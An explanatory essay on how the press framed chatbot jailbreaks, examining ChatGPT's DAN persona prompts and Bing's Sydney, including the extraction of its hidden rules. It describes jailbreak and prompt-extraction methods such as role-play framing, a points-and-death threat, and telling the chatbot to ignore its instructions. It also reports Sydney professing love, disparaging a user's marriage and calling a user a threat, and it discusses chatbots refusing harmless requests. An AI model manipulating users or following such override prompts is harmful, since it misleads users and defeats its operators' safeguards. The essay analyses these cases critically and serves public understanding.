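# Jailbreaks in the news: security flaw or hidden mind

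## What a jailbreak is and the two ways of reporting one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chatbot to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are all the measures a company uses to prevent harmful output, including training the model to refuse, filters around the model, monitoring, and account rules. People have traded jailbreaks since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the press has reported them in two main ways. Some journalists describe a jailbreak as a failed safeguard that could let somebody misuse the product. Others describe it as the model revealing what it really thinks or wants. The same exchange can be reported both ways, and judging between them requires some knowledge of how a chatbot comes to refuse requests.

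### How a chatbot comes to refuse

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a program that continues text. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers have the program predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the internet. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that to continue a story or a forum argument plausibly, the model needs some representation of what the people in it believe and want, as well as of grammar. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, call the characters represented in this way personas.

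To make such a program act as an assistant, developers give it a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. The dialogue stops where the Assistant's next line should begin, and the model writes that line. In 2021, researchers made a rudimentary assistant this way by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

Developers now add a second phase, post-training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual stages in its guide to attacks on AI systems. People write ideal answers, and the model trains on them. People also compare answers and mark the better one. A separate model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that this model scores highly. Refusals come largely from this phase. A refusal is generated like any other text, and training has made it likely to follow certain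 kinds of request.

Companies also add safeguards outside the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company gives the model before the user's first message. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block requests or answers they classify as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one that checks the answer as the model generates it and another that checks the user's input, partly to catch attempts to get round the first. Companies police accounts too. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, that OpenAI warns, suspends or bans users who keep breaking its rules.

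The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for this layering, which limits the damage when one safeguard fails. Anthropic described its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 in the same terms, writing that no single mechanism was a perfect defence but that the combination made the model very difficult to misuse.

### What a jailbreak does

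A refusal is the likely continuation of one kind of conversation, so a user can try to turn the conversation into another kind. Many jailbreaks put a request inside role-play, fiction or a translation exercise, where an answer fits the surrounding text better than a refusal would. Others are strings of near-gibberish found by computer search. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, calls the first kind prompt-level jailbreaks and the second token-level jailbreaks. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.

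In the attacks that Marks and colleagues discuss, the gibberish comes from a search for a string that makes the model start its answer with words of agreement. After that start, the most probable continuation is to comply. They compare these attacks to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the story's author drunk.

A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic designed its classifiers to defend against universal jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks stop working after a while. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz to expect "sort of a race" in which companies change their models and users find new ways in.

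The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from telephones. iPhone owners used it for removing Apple's restrictions so that they could run other companies' software. A Way with Words' *jailbreak*, a dictionary entry, quotes a blog post of 8 October 2007 that already treats it as an ordinary verb. The *Cybersecurity Lexicon* traces it to "jail", the term in Unix-style operating systems for a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach. Because a chatbot, unlike a telephone, produces sentences in the first person, the word suggests a prisoner, and a reporter who uses it has gone some way towards a story about somebody inside.

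Jailbreaking also overlaps with prompt injection, which means text that makes a model follow someone else's instructions instead of those it was given. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined that term, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using it for jailbreaks. By his definitions, reprinted on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into a model, while a prompt injection attacks an application built on top of a model, by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions. NIST's glossary instead defines a jailbreak by its purpose and a prompt injection by its method, so one message can be both, for instance when it overrides a system prompt to get forbidden output.

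The difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection matters in a news story because it can change who the attacker is. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is normally its user. In a prompt injection, the user may be the victim, because the hostile text can be in a web page or document that the chatbot reads. Riedl described a harmless trick that also relied on text in a web page. The professor added false details to a personal web page in white text on a white background. A day or two later, Bing's chatbot named Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a thought experiment, as one of Riedl's friends.

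### Four questions for a news story

A frame is a way of telling a story that defines what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what should be done. This definition comes from the communication scholar Entman's article *Framing* (1993). For Entman, framing means picking out certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side.

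Much of a frame's effect comes from what it leaves out. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

Entman's four functions can be written as four questions. The table gives the answers for the security-flaw frame, which presents a jailbreak as a failed safeguard that people can exploit, and for the hidden-mind frame, which presents it as revealing the model's real attitudes, wishes or character.

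| Question | Security-flaw frame | Hidden-mind frame |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | People can get harmful output from the product | The model has attitudes or wishes that its normal manner conceals |
| What caused it? | A weak safeguard and a user who got past it | The model's own nature, which training covered over |
| Who is to blame? | The company that left the gap, the user who exploited it, or both | The model, and the company for making or releasing it |
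| What should be done? | Fix the gap, test more, act against abusers | Retrain the model, restrain it or withdraw it |

The company can be blamed for careless protection if a jailbreak is reported as a security flaw, or for creating something dangerous if it is reported as a glimpse of a hidden mind. The wording may also shift blame away from the company. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

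Suppose a user persuades a shop's chatbot to play a rude character, and in that role it writes that the shop's customers are idiots. A newspaper headline such as "Loophole lets users make shop chatbot insult customers" would be coded as reporting a security flaw, and "Shop chatbot reveals what it really thinks of customers" would be coded as reporting a hidden mind.

In the first headline, the problem is abuse of a product, the cause is a loophole, and the blame falls on whoever left it open and on the users who used it. The headline states no remedy, though "loophole" implies that it should be closed. In the second headline, the problem is contempt for customers and the cause is the chatbot's own opinion. The word "really" conveys the moral judgement by implying that the chatbot's usual politeness is a pretence. This headline has no remedy, but it can still be coded because Entman allows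 that a frame in a given text may lack some of the four functions. It also doesn't mention a user, so a reader would not learn that anybody had asked for the insult.

Real stories often mix the two. Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* has a hidden-mind headline and an illustration of a smiling face with a tentacled monster behind it. The article itself is mostly about security. It covers researchers who attack chatbots to find weaknesses, developers who patch them, and the danger that a patched chatbot will refuse an innocent question about killing a mosquito. The headline and body therefore need separate codes. Entman distinguishes between scattering contrary facts through a story and challenging its dominant frame, and a paragraph about patches far down the page may do little to counter the frame set by the headline and illustration.

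The monster was also familiar before any chatbot existed, so a reporter who chooses the hidden-mind frame has little to explain. Entman places frames in culture as well as in texts, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, suggests that one of the most common frames for the technology is the humanlike machine of films such as *The Terminator*.

### The game and the censored speaker

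Two minor frames recur alongside the main pair. One treats the jailbreak as a joke or a game. Alex Albert, a student who ran a website where visitors voted on one another's jailbreaks, told Metz that a successful one felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society saw mostly "playful hacker behavior", in a tradition that goes back to the telephone hackers of the 1950s. In this frame, the problem is a puzzle, jailbreaks succeed through ingenuity, and the judgement is closer to admiration than blame, so there is hardly any remedy to discuss. Metz's article also mentions "potential security holes" and reports that OpenAI's president was considering payments for people who found weak spots, a remedy that fits the security-flaw frame.

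The other lesser frame treats the jailbreak as freeing a censored speaker. It blames the company for its rules and proposes removing the safeguards. Like the hidden-mind frame, it assumes that a truer voice lies underneath, but it welcomes that voice. Keturakis finds the same plot in the jailbreaks themselves and counts rebellion for freedom among the most effective scenarios, reasoning that language models copy human communication, which is full of such stories. If the prompt tells a story about a captive breaking loose, a model that continues the story will produce a captive's speech. A reporter who quotes that speech without the prompt makes it look like the model's own testimony.

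### What a jailbroken answer can be evidence of

Researchers have not settled whether a language model has purposes of its own behind the Assistant character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable purposes. At the other end, it is more like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no purposes. They are unsure how much of an AI system's behavior the Assistant character explains.

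On another reading, a jailbreak that produces a cruel answer may simply have exchanged one character for another, without unmasking anything. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares personas to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real. *Method, Mind, and Morality* summarises a similar view from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who speak of "role play" among many possible characters.

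A jailbroken answer might be evidence of four things, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before:

1. Knowledge held in the model.
2. Hidden instructions, such as the system prompt.
3. A disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many different prompts.
4. A lasting attitude, meaning a view or wish that belongs to the model and outlasts the role it is playing.

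A security-flaw story requires only that the safeguard failed, though it becomes more serious if the answer contains real dangerous knowledge. A hidden-mind story requires the model to have at least a disposition, and usually a lasting attitude.

Knowledge is the easiest to establish. If an answer is correct, and neither the user nor a web search supplied the content, one transcript can show that the model held the information. Someone has to check the answer, because chatbots also state false things confidently. Specialists are not surprised that dangerous knowledge survives safety training. NIST notes that attackers can try to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities that later training had curbed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* similarly reports that Claude Fable 5, without its safeguards, has the same hacking abilities as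 Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release.

Hidden instructions are harder to verify, since an outsider cannot look them up. NIST uses the term "prompt extraction" for getting a model to reveal them. But a model can invent a plausible set of rules when a user demands to see its instructions. The text is more credible if different people get the same wording using different prompts in separate conversations, and the company can settle the matter by confirming it.

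A single transcript, however striking, is almost worthless as evidence of a disposition. The test has to vary the wording and count the results, preferably against a comparison model. Marks and colleagues ran such a test without a jailbreak. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to prefer and a harmful one it had tended to avoid. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model fill it in. In one version, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. It still favored the preferred task when they repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, while the same model before post-training typically chose the two results about equally often. This is good evidence of a tendency, and it appeared even though the model was continuing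 the user's words and not the Assistant's.

To claim that a model has a lasting attitude, a tester needs all of this and an argument about the cause. The tendency must hold when the prompt does not suggest it and when the model is playing other characters, and the tester must rule out imitation. The same researchers show how easily imitation can be mistaken for confession. They started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model name the goal. It said making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in fiction. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have produced that goal, and likely that the model drew it from the fiction in its training data.

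## DAN, the ChatGPT character reported as an evil twin (2022–2023)

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a character that Reddit users began getting ChatGPT to play in December 2022, about two weeks after the chatbot's release. As DAN, ChatGPT swore, gave opinions and answered some questions it would otherwise refuse. Several news outlets introduced DAN as ChatGPT's "evil twin" or "dark side", and some political commentators took it for an honest voice that OpenAI had tried to silence. Users posted the prompts publicly, so anyone can check how much of DAN's personality came from the prompts.

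### From a student's experiment to DAN 5.0

The best-known early version came from a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who posted as walkerspider and gave reporters only the name Walker. He told Business Insider (Getahun, *Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023) that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. Others on the ChatGPT forum were making deliberately "evil" versions, but Walker wanted a neutral one that would ignore the restrictions, some of which he thought blocked harmless material. He described the aim differently in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), saying it was to tell the chatbot, "Be your real self."

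*ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in the internet joke encyclopedia Know Your Meme, credits the first instructions to another user, Seabout, on 15 December. But Seabout's post was titled "The Human version of DAN", so it was probably a variation on an existing character.

The prompt began to fail within days. Users suspected that OpenAI was blocking it, and they reworded it and numbered each new version. DAN 2.0 followed on 16 December and DAN 3.0 on 9 January.

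On 4 February 2023 a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game. The character began with 35 tokens (points), lost four for each refusal, and would "die" if it ran out. Users could not carry this out, and the Post called it "an empty threat", but SessionGloomy wrote that it seemed to scare DAN into submission. A tweet about the game got almost 7,300 likes in a day. The version numbers only counted rewrites of the prompt, but Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* mistook them for a count of deaths, reporting that DAN had "suffered five main deaths" and was now on version 6.0.

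DAN didn't work very well. CNBC got it to write a violent haiku, but it refused to write a more violent one, and CNBC concluded that the jailbreak worked "sporadically at best", according to Newsio's repost of the story, *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023). Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, got ChatGPT to act afraid but not to help steal candy from a gas station. Gorrell also found twice as many Reddit comments reporting failure as claiming success. These tests support the security-flaw frame, though they suggest the flaw was fairly modest.

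### Headlines and articles

Many headlines presented DAN as a second being. The Post's "evil twin" also appeared in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s evil twin 'DAN' shows the dark side of AI*. Tangermann's Futurism article was titled *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, and the Daily Mail's was *How to use access an unfiltered alter-ego of AI chatbot ChatGPT*. By contrast, Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* began with the users. CNBC's headline fell in between. It was about a jailbreak, but it described the AI breaking "its own rules, or die", although the rules were OpenAI's.

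The table applies the four coding questions to the text of six articles, not their headlines. The last article is Metz's Bloomberg feature from April 2023.

| Article | Problem | Cause | Blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann, Futurism | An "evil alter ego" that ignores OpenAI's rules | A threat that brings out "the evil in ChatGPT" | Users, and OpenAI if it cannot control its product | An update that "plugs the hole" |
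| Tom's Guide | Offensive or false answers reaching people who don't know about DAN | Users coaxing the chatbot into a persona | "the darker corners of the internet" | Learning from DAN before AI gets greater responsibilities |
| The Washington Post | Safeguards that bend easily | A model that produces plausible replies, with safeguards added on top | Mostly OpenAI, for its aggressive releases | None stated |
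| CNBC | Violent and other forbidden content | "coercive methods" | Users | Continuing fixes by OpenAI |
| Vice | Racist and conspiratorial output | Role play, and prejudice in the training data | Users, and companies that choose cheaper fixes | More careful choice of training data |
| Metz, Bloomberg | A puzzle, and an early sign of misuse | Ingenious prompts | Hardly anyone | Possible payments for finding weak spots |

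A full hidden-mind story would blame the model, but none of the six articles does. The suggestion of a hidden mind appears mostly in the headlines and in scattered phrases. The Post used an "evil twin" headline, but its article quoted the computer scientist Luis Ceze saying that "these models aren't thinking" and explained that the most likely reply to a death threat is a frightened one. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the same article under *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*.

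Tom's Guide also mixed the security and hidden-mind frames, explaining that DAN was a persona users had requested but then suggesting that the AI became more compliant because it "fears" dying. It also compared DAN with Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona then in the news for declaring its love to users. In Business Insider's headline, the alter ego "reveals" something, which turns out to be why people enjoy breaking a chatbot's rules. Getahun interviewed three people who wrote DAN prompts and quoted Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative on how jailbreaks help OpenAI patch its filters. But the article also said early ChatGPT could "say what it wanted" once users asked it to ignore its rules.

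Vice's headline was about misuse, but the article argued that DAN's output revealed prejudices in ChatGPT's training data. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited" because what a model has learned from toxic text tends to show up in its output.

Specialist outlets used the same language as popular ones. CNBC opened its story by describing users tapping into ChatGPT's "dark side", and two days later the trade publication Security Today ran *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023). Security Today drew on the CNBC story, and Futurism also credited it, so the wording may have spread partly by copying.

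Metz's feature reads differently because it begins with Alex Albert, the student who collected jailbreaks, and his reasons for writing them. One prompt on Albert's site asked ChatGPT to play an evil confidant and then explain how to pick a lock. The reply addressed the user as "my wicked accomplice". Metz presented the line as the result of a prompt, though it was as good material for an evil-twin story as any other reporter had. She also reported that Albert used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Hemingway. The Bloomberg Law site headlined the feature *Jailbreaking AI Chatbots Is the Tech Industry’s New Pastime* (2023), which presents jailbreaking purely as a game, while Fortune's headline kept that framing and added "despite real-world dangers".

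### Traits that the prompt supplied

The text of DAN 5.0, which Gorrell reprinted, described a self-confident character who had escaped the usual limits on AI and did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. It also told the model to make up information when it had none, and included a threat of death. Reporters then found a rebellious, overconfident and frightened chatbot. Tangermann described "a blackmailed AI that has been forced into a corner", which nearly summarizes the instructions.

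Small details came from the prompt as well. DAN ended its answer about Hitler with "Stay in character!", which the Post described as "almost as if reminding itself". The model had copied the phrase from Walker's prompt, which gave it as the reminder a user would type whenever ChatGPT slipped out of the role.

The most misleading case involved a sentence in which DAN endorsed violence and discrimination. The Latch's *Enter ‘Dark ChatGPT’* opened with the sentence and followed it with "Thus spoke ChatGPT". Kotaku printed the sentence along with the request that prompted it, in which SessionGloomy asked for a brief sentence that would violate OpenAI's content guidelines. The answer is therefore evidence that the filter failed, but not of what ChatGPT favours.

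The Post reported that DAN professed a deep desire to become a real person, which Walker's prompt did not request. But machines that long to be human are common in the fiction that models imitate. The newsletter dot.LA described the program as "just play-acting", a view that researchers later developed.

### The same question, answered twice

Some versions of the prompt made ChatGPT answer each question twice, once as itself and once as DAN. This gave reporters ready-made comparisons, including one in BetaNews' *Meet DAN, ChatGPT's uncensored alter ego*.

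| Question | Plain ChatGPT | DAN | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the date and time? | Unable to give them | An invented date and time, with a boast of access to any information | Kotaku |
| What are your thoughts on Hitler? | No thoughts or opinions | "complex and multifaceted" thoughts, noting both his atrocities and his historical context | Kotaku |
| Why is Donald Trump a positive role model? | No "subjective statements" about politicians | Praise for his bold decisions | CNBC |
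| What is 1 + 1? | 2 | 2, with swearing | Tangermann |
| What is ChatGPT's political bias? | None | "a mixture of anarchism and communism" | Daily Mail |
| Do you want to be free of your filters? | A warning about AI without limits | Yes | BetaNews |

The two answers to the sum differed only in manner. DAN had no information about the date that ChatGPT lacked, and the prompt had given telling the time as an example of what DAN could do. The Trump question does show a restriction, since listing the reasons someone might give for admiring a politician is an ordinary writing task.

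The two answers about bias are equally poor evidence, because DAN was a character told to be outrageous and OpenAI had trained plain ChatGPT to give that sort of denial.

DAN was not fully separate from ChatGPT. When Vice asked it for the worst word it knew and for a government secret, it refused both times, adding the words "even as DAN".

### DAN as the censored truth

Some users valued DAN because they believed OpenAI had given ChatGPT left-wing politics. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that the chatbot had "sociopolitical biases built into it" and that DAN made them easier to show. In *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, SessionGloomy told Pero that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship", though he also described it as something like a hobby. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023) noted that some conservatives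 regarded limits on hate speech as political bias.

Tamás Orbán wrote in The European Conservative's *Bypassing Political Bias in AI* that users had turned to DAN "to get unbiased answers". By his account, ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Trump, and it favoured liberal positions on gender, racism and refugees. DAN said that the United States had invaded Iraq for oil, that corporations paid politicians to support immigration, and that the 2020 election was stolen. Orbán granted that DAN was not always correct, but he still presented its answer about deaths from Covid vaccines as a confession, writing that DAN "admits" to them.

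This complaint is partly sound. Refusals reflect a company's choices, which can favour one side and can also make a chatbot less accurate. Orbán describes a user who asked about the writer H. P. Lovecraft's cat, which had a racial slur for a name. ChatGPT replied that Lovecraft never owned a cat, while DAN gave the name, so the jailbreak did recover knowledge that the normal answer had denied.

Questionnaire results are also better evidence of a political lean than anything DAN said. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists two 2023 studies that gave ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5, the Political Compass, a questionnaire with one economic and one social scale. Both studies placed it on the libertarian left. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran the test 100 times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without assigning a role, and both models scored as libertarian left. So Vice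 went too far in replying that ChatGPT had "simply been prevented from lying" and from harming marginalized groups. However, the 2023 studies forced the model to pick an option, while in ordinary use it often declined to take a side.

When the researchers assigned GPT-4 each of the four political orientations, its answers shifted to match each one. GPT-3.5, the older model, adapted less well. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT also adjusts its answers to the politics it infers from what users have told it, although its answers to users who gave no information were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. These results suggest that ChatGPT leans left by default but changes its answers to suit a role or an audience. They give no reason to treat DAN, or any other role, as the real ChatGPT.

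DAN's own opinions weren't consistently conservative, either. The claim that the Iraq war was about oil is at least as common on the left. DAN consistently favored the unofficial version of events, as one would expect from a character defined by breaking rules and presenting unverified information. The Daily Mail wrote that DAN's responses "reveal its controversial opinions that had otherwise been repressed", and the next example in its article was DAN's statement that the Earth is flat.

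People could dispute who should set ChatGPT's limits whether or not DAN was right. On 16 February 2023, Bass reported that OpenAI had publicly promised to fix the chatbot's biases and would also let users customize it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said in an interview quoted by Pero that people were jailbreaking ChatGPT because the company hadn't yet worked out how to give them enough control.

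## Bing's chatbot Sydney: a leaked prompt and a declaration of love (2023)

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot it added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. OpenAI supplied the underlying model. Within ten days, reporters had a security story, in which two students extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, and a hidden-mind story, in which it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Sydney looked much more like something that had been there all along than DAN did, because its name and rules came from Microsoft, which had kept them secret, while DAN's personality came from prompts that Reddit users wrote and posted.

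### The leaked instructions

Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, posted the chatbot's system prompt on Twitter on 9 February. According to Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney*, Liu asked the chatbot to ignore its instructions and report the text that came before the conversation. It replied that it could not ignore its instructions, but then began to print them. In the extract that Willison published, one rule barred the chatbot from disclosing the name Sydney. Another told it to refuse requests for the rules, "as they are confidential and permanent".

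Some people suspected that the rules were a hoax. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023) reports that Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, then obtained them with a different prompt in which he posed as a developer. Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine and said that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project, which the company was phasing out.

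The leak is therefore good evidence that the chatbot had hidden instructions. These show what Microsoft wanted the chatbot to do, but they aren't evidence that it had wishes of its own. Some readers missed this even with the name "Sydney". Pirate Wires (2023) complained that many people believed the AI had named itself.

Journalists mostly reported the leak as a security flaw, though they disagreed about what kind. Willison's timeline of the launch in *Notes from Bing Chat* includes Ars Technica's headline of 10 February, "AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack". MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* credited Ars Technica and used the same term. The Verge wrote of "prompt exploits" and, in a later story, called them "jailbreaks". Both "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" fit, since Liu's message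 overrode the company's instructions and produced text that a safeguard was meant to block.

Liu's method had stopped working by Friday 10 February, though he told Ars Technica he suspected that others would still work. The story so far read like one about a security flaw, with a weakness, someone who exploited it and a patch. Only an occasional phrase suggested that the chatbot had a mind, such as the end of Neowin's headline, which described it as "getting mad".

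### Roose's two hours

Kevin Roose's column appeared in the New York Times on 16 February under the headline "A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled". The paper also published the transcript of the two-hour conversation, which runs to about 10,000 words. Pirate Wires said the column was framed dishonestly but accepted that the transcript seemed authentic and complete. The transcript is therefore better evidence than most of the popular Sydney screenshots, which Pirate Wires described as crudely cut, impossible to corroborate, or both.

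According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot wrote early in the conversation that it was not stressed but that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry". It added that people had been asking it for jokes about religion, ethnicity and other traits, and that it had refused. Fortune reported this as something the chatbot "revealed". But one of the leaked rules required Sydney to decline jokes "that can hurt a group of people", and the chatbot had no memory of other users' conversations, so it had probably made up the story from that rule.

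Roose then asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that a person hides. In the published transcript, it replied that it did not know, but that maybe it did. Roose encouraged it to go on, and it wrote "I want to be alive". The Next Big Idea Club's introduction to an interview with Roose also mentions desires to engineer deadly viruses and steal nuclear codes.

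These answers are weak evidence of anything the model wanted. Asking about a shadow self invites hidden and forbidden wishes, and a model has plenty of science fiction to imitate. Roose's question specified what sort of answer would fit, though it dictated the answer less closely than the DAN prompts had, since he mentioned neither viruses nor nuclear codes.

The declaration of love is harder to explain this way, because someone who asks about a shadow self is not asking for romance. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), an NPR story, recounts that the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it was in love with Roose and told him he was the first person who had listened to it. The chatbot also told him that his spouse did not love him, and it kept returning to the subject.

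Roose had not asked for a declaration of love. But he had spent part of the conversation asking the chatbot about its feelings and its hidden self, and in fiction a confession of love often follows that kind of scene. The chatbot's claim that nobody had listened to it before also fits such a scene, but it had no memory of earlier sessions on which to base that claim.

### Whether this was a jailbreak

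Roose's questions about the shadow self come close to a jailbreak. The leaked rules, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, covered users who tried to manipulate Sydney through "testing, acting". Sydney was supposed to respond by adding a disclaimer or doing something similar but harmless. Asking a chatbot to speak for its dark side is asking it to act, and the fantasies about viruses are the sort of output safeguards are meant to prevent.

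The love declaration doesn't fit the definition nearly as well. Roose didn't need to get around a safeguard to obtain it, and he wasn't trying to, so it was closer to a malfunction. The Verge made roughly this distinction when it listed "strange behavior" separately from the jailbreaks that exposed the rules.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, described a much clearer attempt at a jailbreak. He first copied the prompts from other people's strange conversations with the chatbot, but couldn't reproduce the results. He then asked it about von Hagen, who had published its rules. It replied that von Hagen seemed friendly and that it wouldn't seek revenge even if he harmed it. When Thompson told it to pretend to be a Sydney without rules, it wrote several paragraphs about how it might take revenge, but the text disappeared before he could save it. The chatbot refused his repeated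 requests to restore the answer.

In a new session, Thompson sympathised with Sydney and asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. The chatbot named this character Venom and speculated about how Venom might embarrass Liu, but added that this would not be nice. Later it produced another opposite called Fury and a freer version of itself called Riley. Thompson wrote of learning to "unlock Sydney", which suggests that someone was locked inside. His account also supports a more ordinary reading, in which a user asks for new characters and the program supplies them.

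Calling Roose's conversation a jailbreak implies that Roose was partly responsible for the result. If the chatbot declared its love without a jailbreak, Microsoft is more responsible, because an ordinary customer could have had the same experience.

### From "unhinged" to "alien"

Journalists were describing Bing's emotions before Roose's column appeared. On 14 February, Pringle (2023) wrote in the headline of *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* that Bing "feels sad and scared". The headline on Roose's column described only his reaction, but some later headlines attributed wishes to Bing. A Google News page shows two that don't mention the question about a shadow self. In Stacy Liberatore's, Bing "wants to unleash 'destruction' on the internet", and in Joe Silverstein's, the bot tells a reporter that it wants to be alive.

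The Associated Press treated the chatbot as an interviewee. Matt O'Brien's story, *Is Bing too belligerent?*, reported that the chatbot might insult or threaten users who crossed it. In a passage that Willison quotes, O'Brien wrote that Microsoft had declined further comment but that "Bing itself agreed to comment", and then printed its complaint about unfair coverage. GBH reported that O'Brien knew the program could not think or feel, but he told NPR that knowing how it worked "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled".

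TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* came closest to a complete hidden-mind story. It described an AI with "inscrutable motives" and attributed the problem to training that changed only the AI's manner. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, compared that training to "a nice little mask" with a smiley face, which an unexpected prompt could knock off. TIME presented DAN and Sydney as two cases of the mask slipping. It blamed companies racing to release products and proposed more work on aligning AI with human values.

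Leahy told TIME that good and evil "don't really make sense" when applied to something as alien as Sydney. The Ringer's podcast *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), with Roose as its guest, similarly introduced the technology as "almost like the discovery of an alien intelligence". The law professor Dorf (2023), in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal*, called the transcript "deeply disturbing". The title is an astronaut's line in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, spoken to a computer that has turned against the crew.

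Thompson came closer to treating Sydney as a censored speaker. He did not believe it was sentient, but he wanted a company to sell it "without the chains". He also asked whether Microsoft and OpenAI had done a poor job of restraining Sydney, which would be a security failure, or whether Sydney was "simply too strong", which would suggest a powerful hidden character.

Besides reporting on the rules, The Verge wrote that Bing had been "emotionally manipulating people". On 17 February it ran an essay by James Vincent that disputed the idea of a hidden being. Roblog's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (2023) quotes Vincent's argument that people mistake chatbots for the superintelligent machines of fiction partly because "they're trained on those same tales".

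### Long conversations and the five-turn limit

Microsoft described a product that malfunctioned in long sessions, not a security flaw or a hidden mind. The company published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, on the evening of 15 February, hours before Roose's column appeared. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful answers or an unintended tone.

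The post gave two reasons. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Microsoft said the second problem took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't encounter it. By using the word "provoked", Microsoft attributed part of the cause to users, as it did again in a 2024 statement about Copilot, the chatbot's later name.

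The explanation is plausible but limited. After two hours, most of the text the model is continuing is the conversation itself, and the company's instructions are far back at the beginning. Consistent with this, Thompson noticed that when his questions triggered a web search, the results tended to bring back Bing's ordinary manner, apparently because the latest answer had so much influence on the next.

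But long conversations don't explain all of Bing's behavior. Five days after von Hagen posted Bing's rules, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him, and it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". TIME presents this as Bing's answer to a simple question, with no long session leading up to it.

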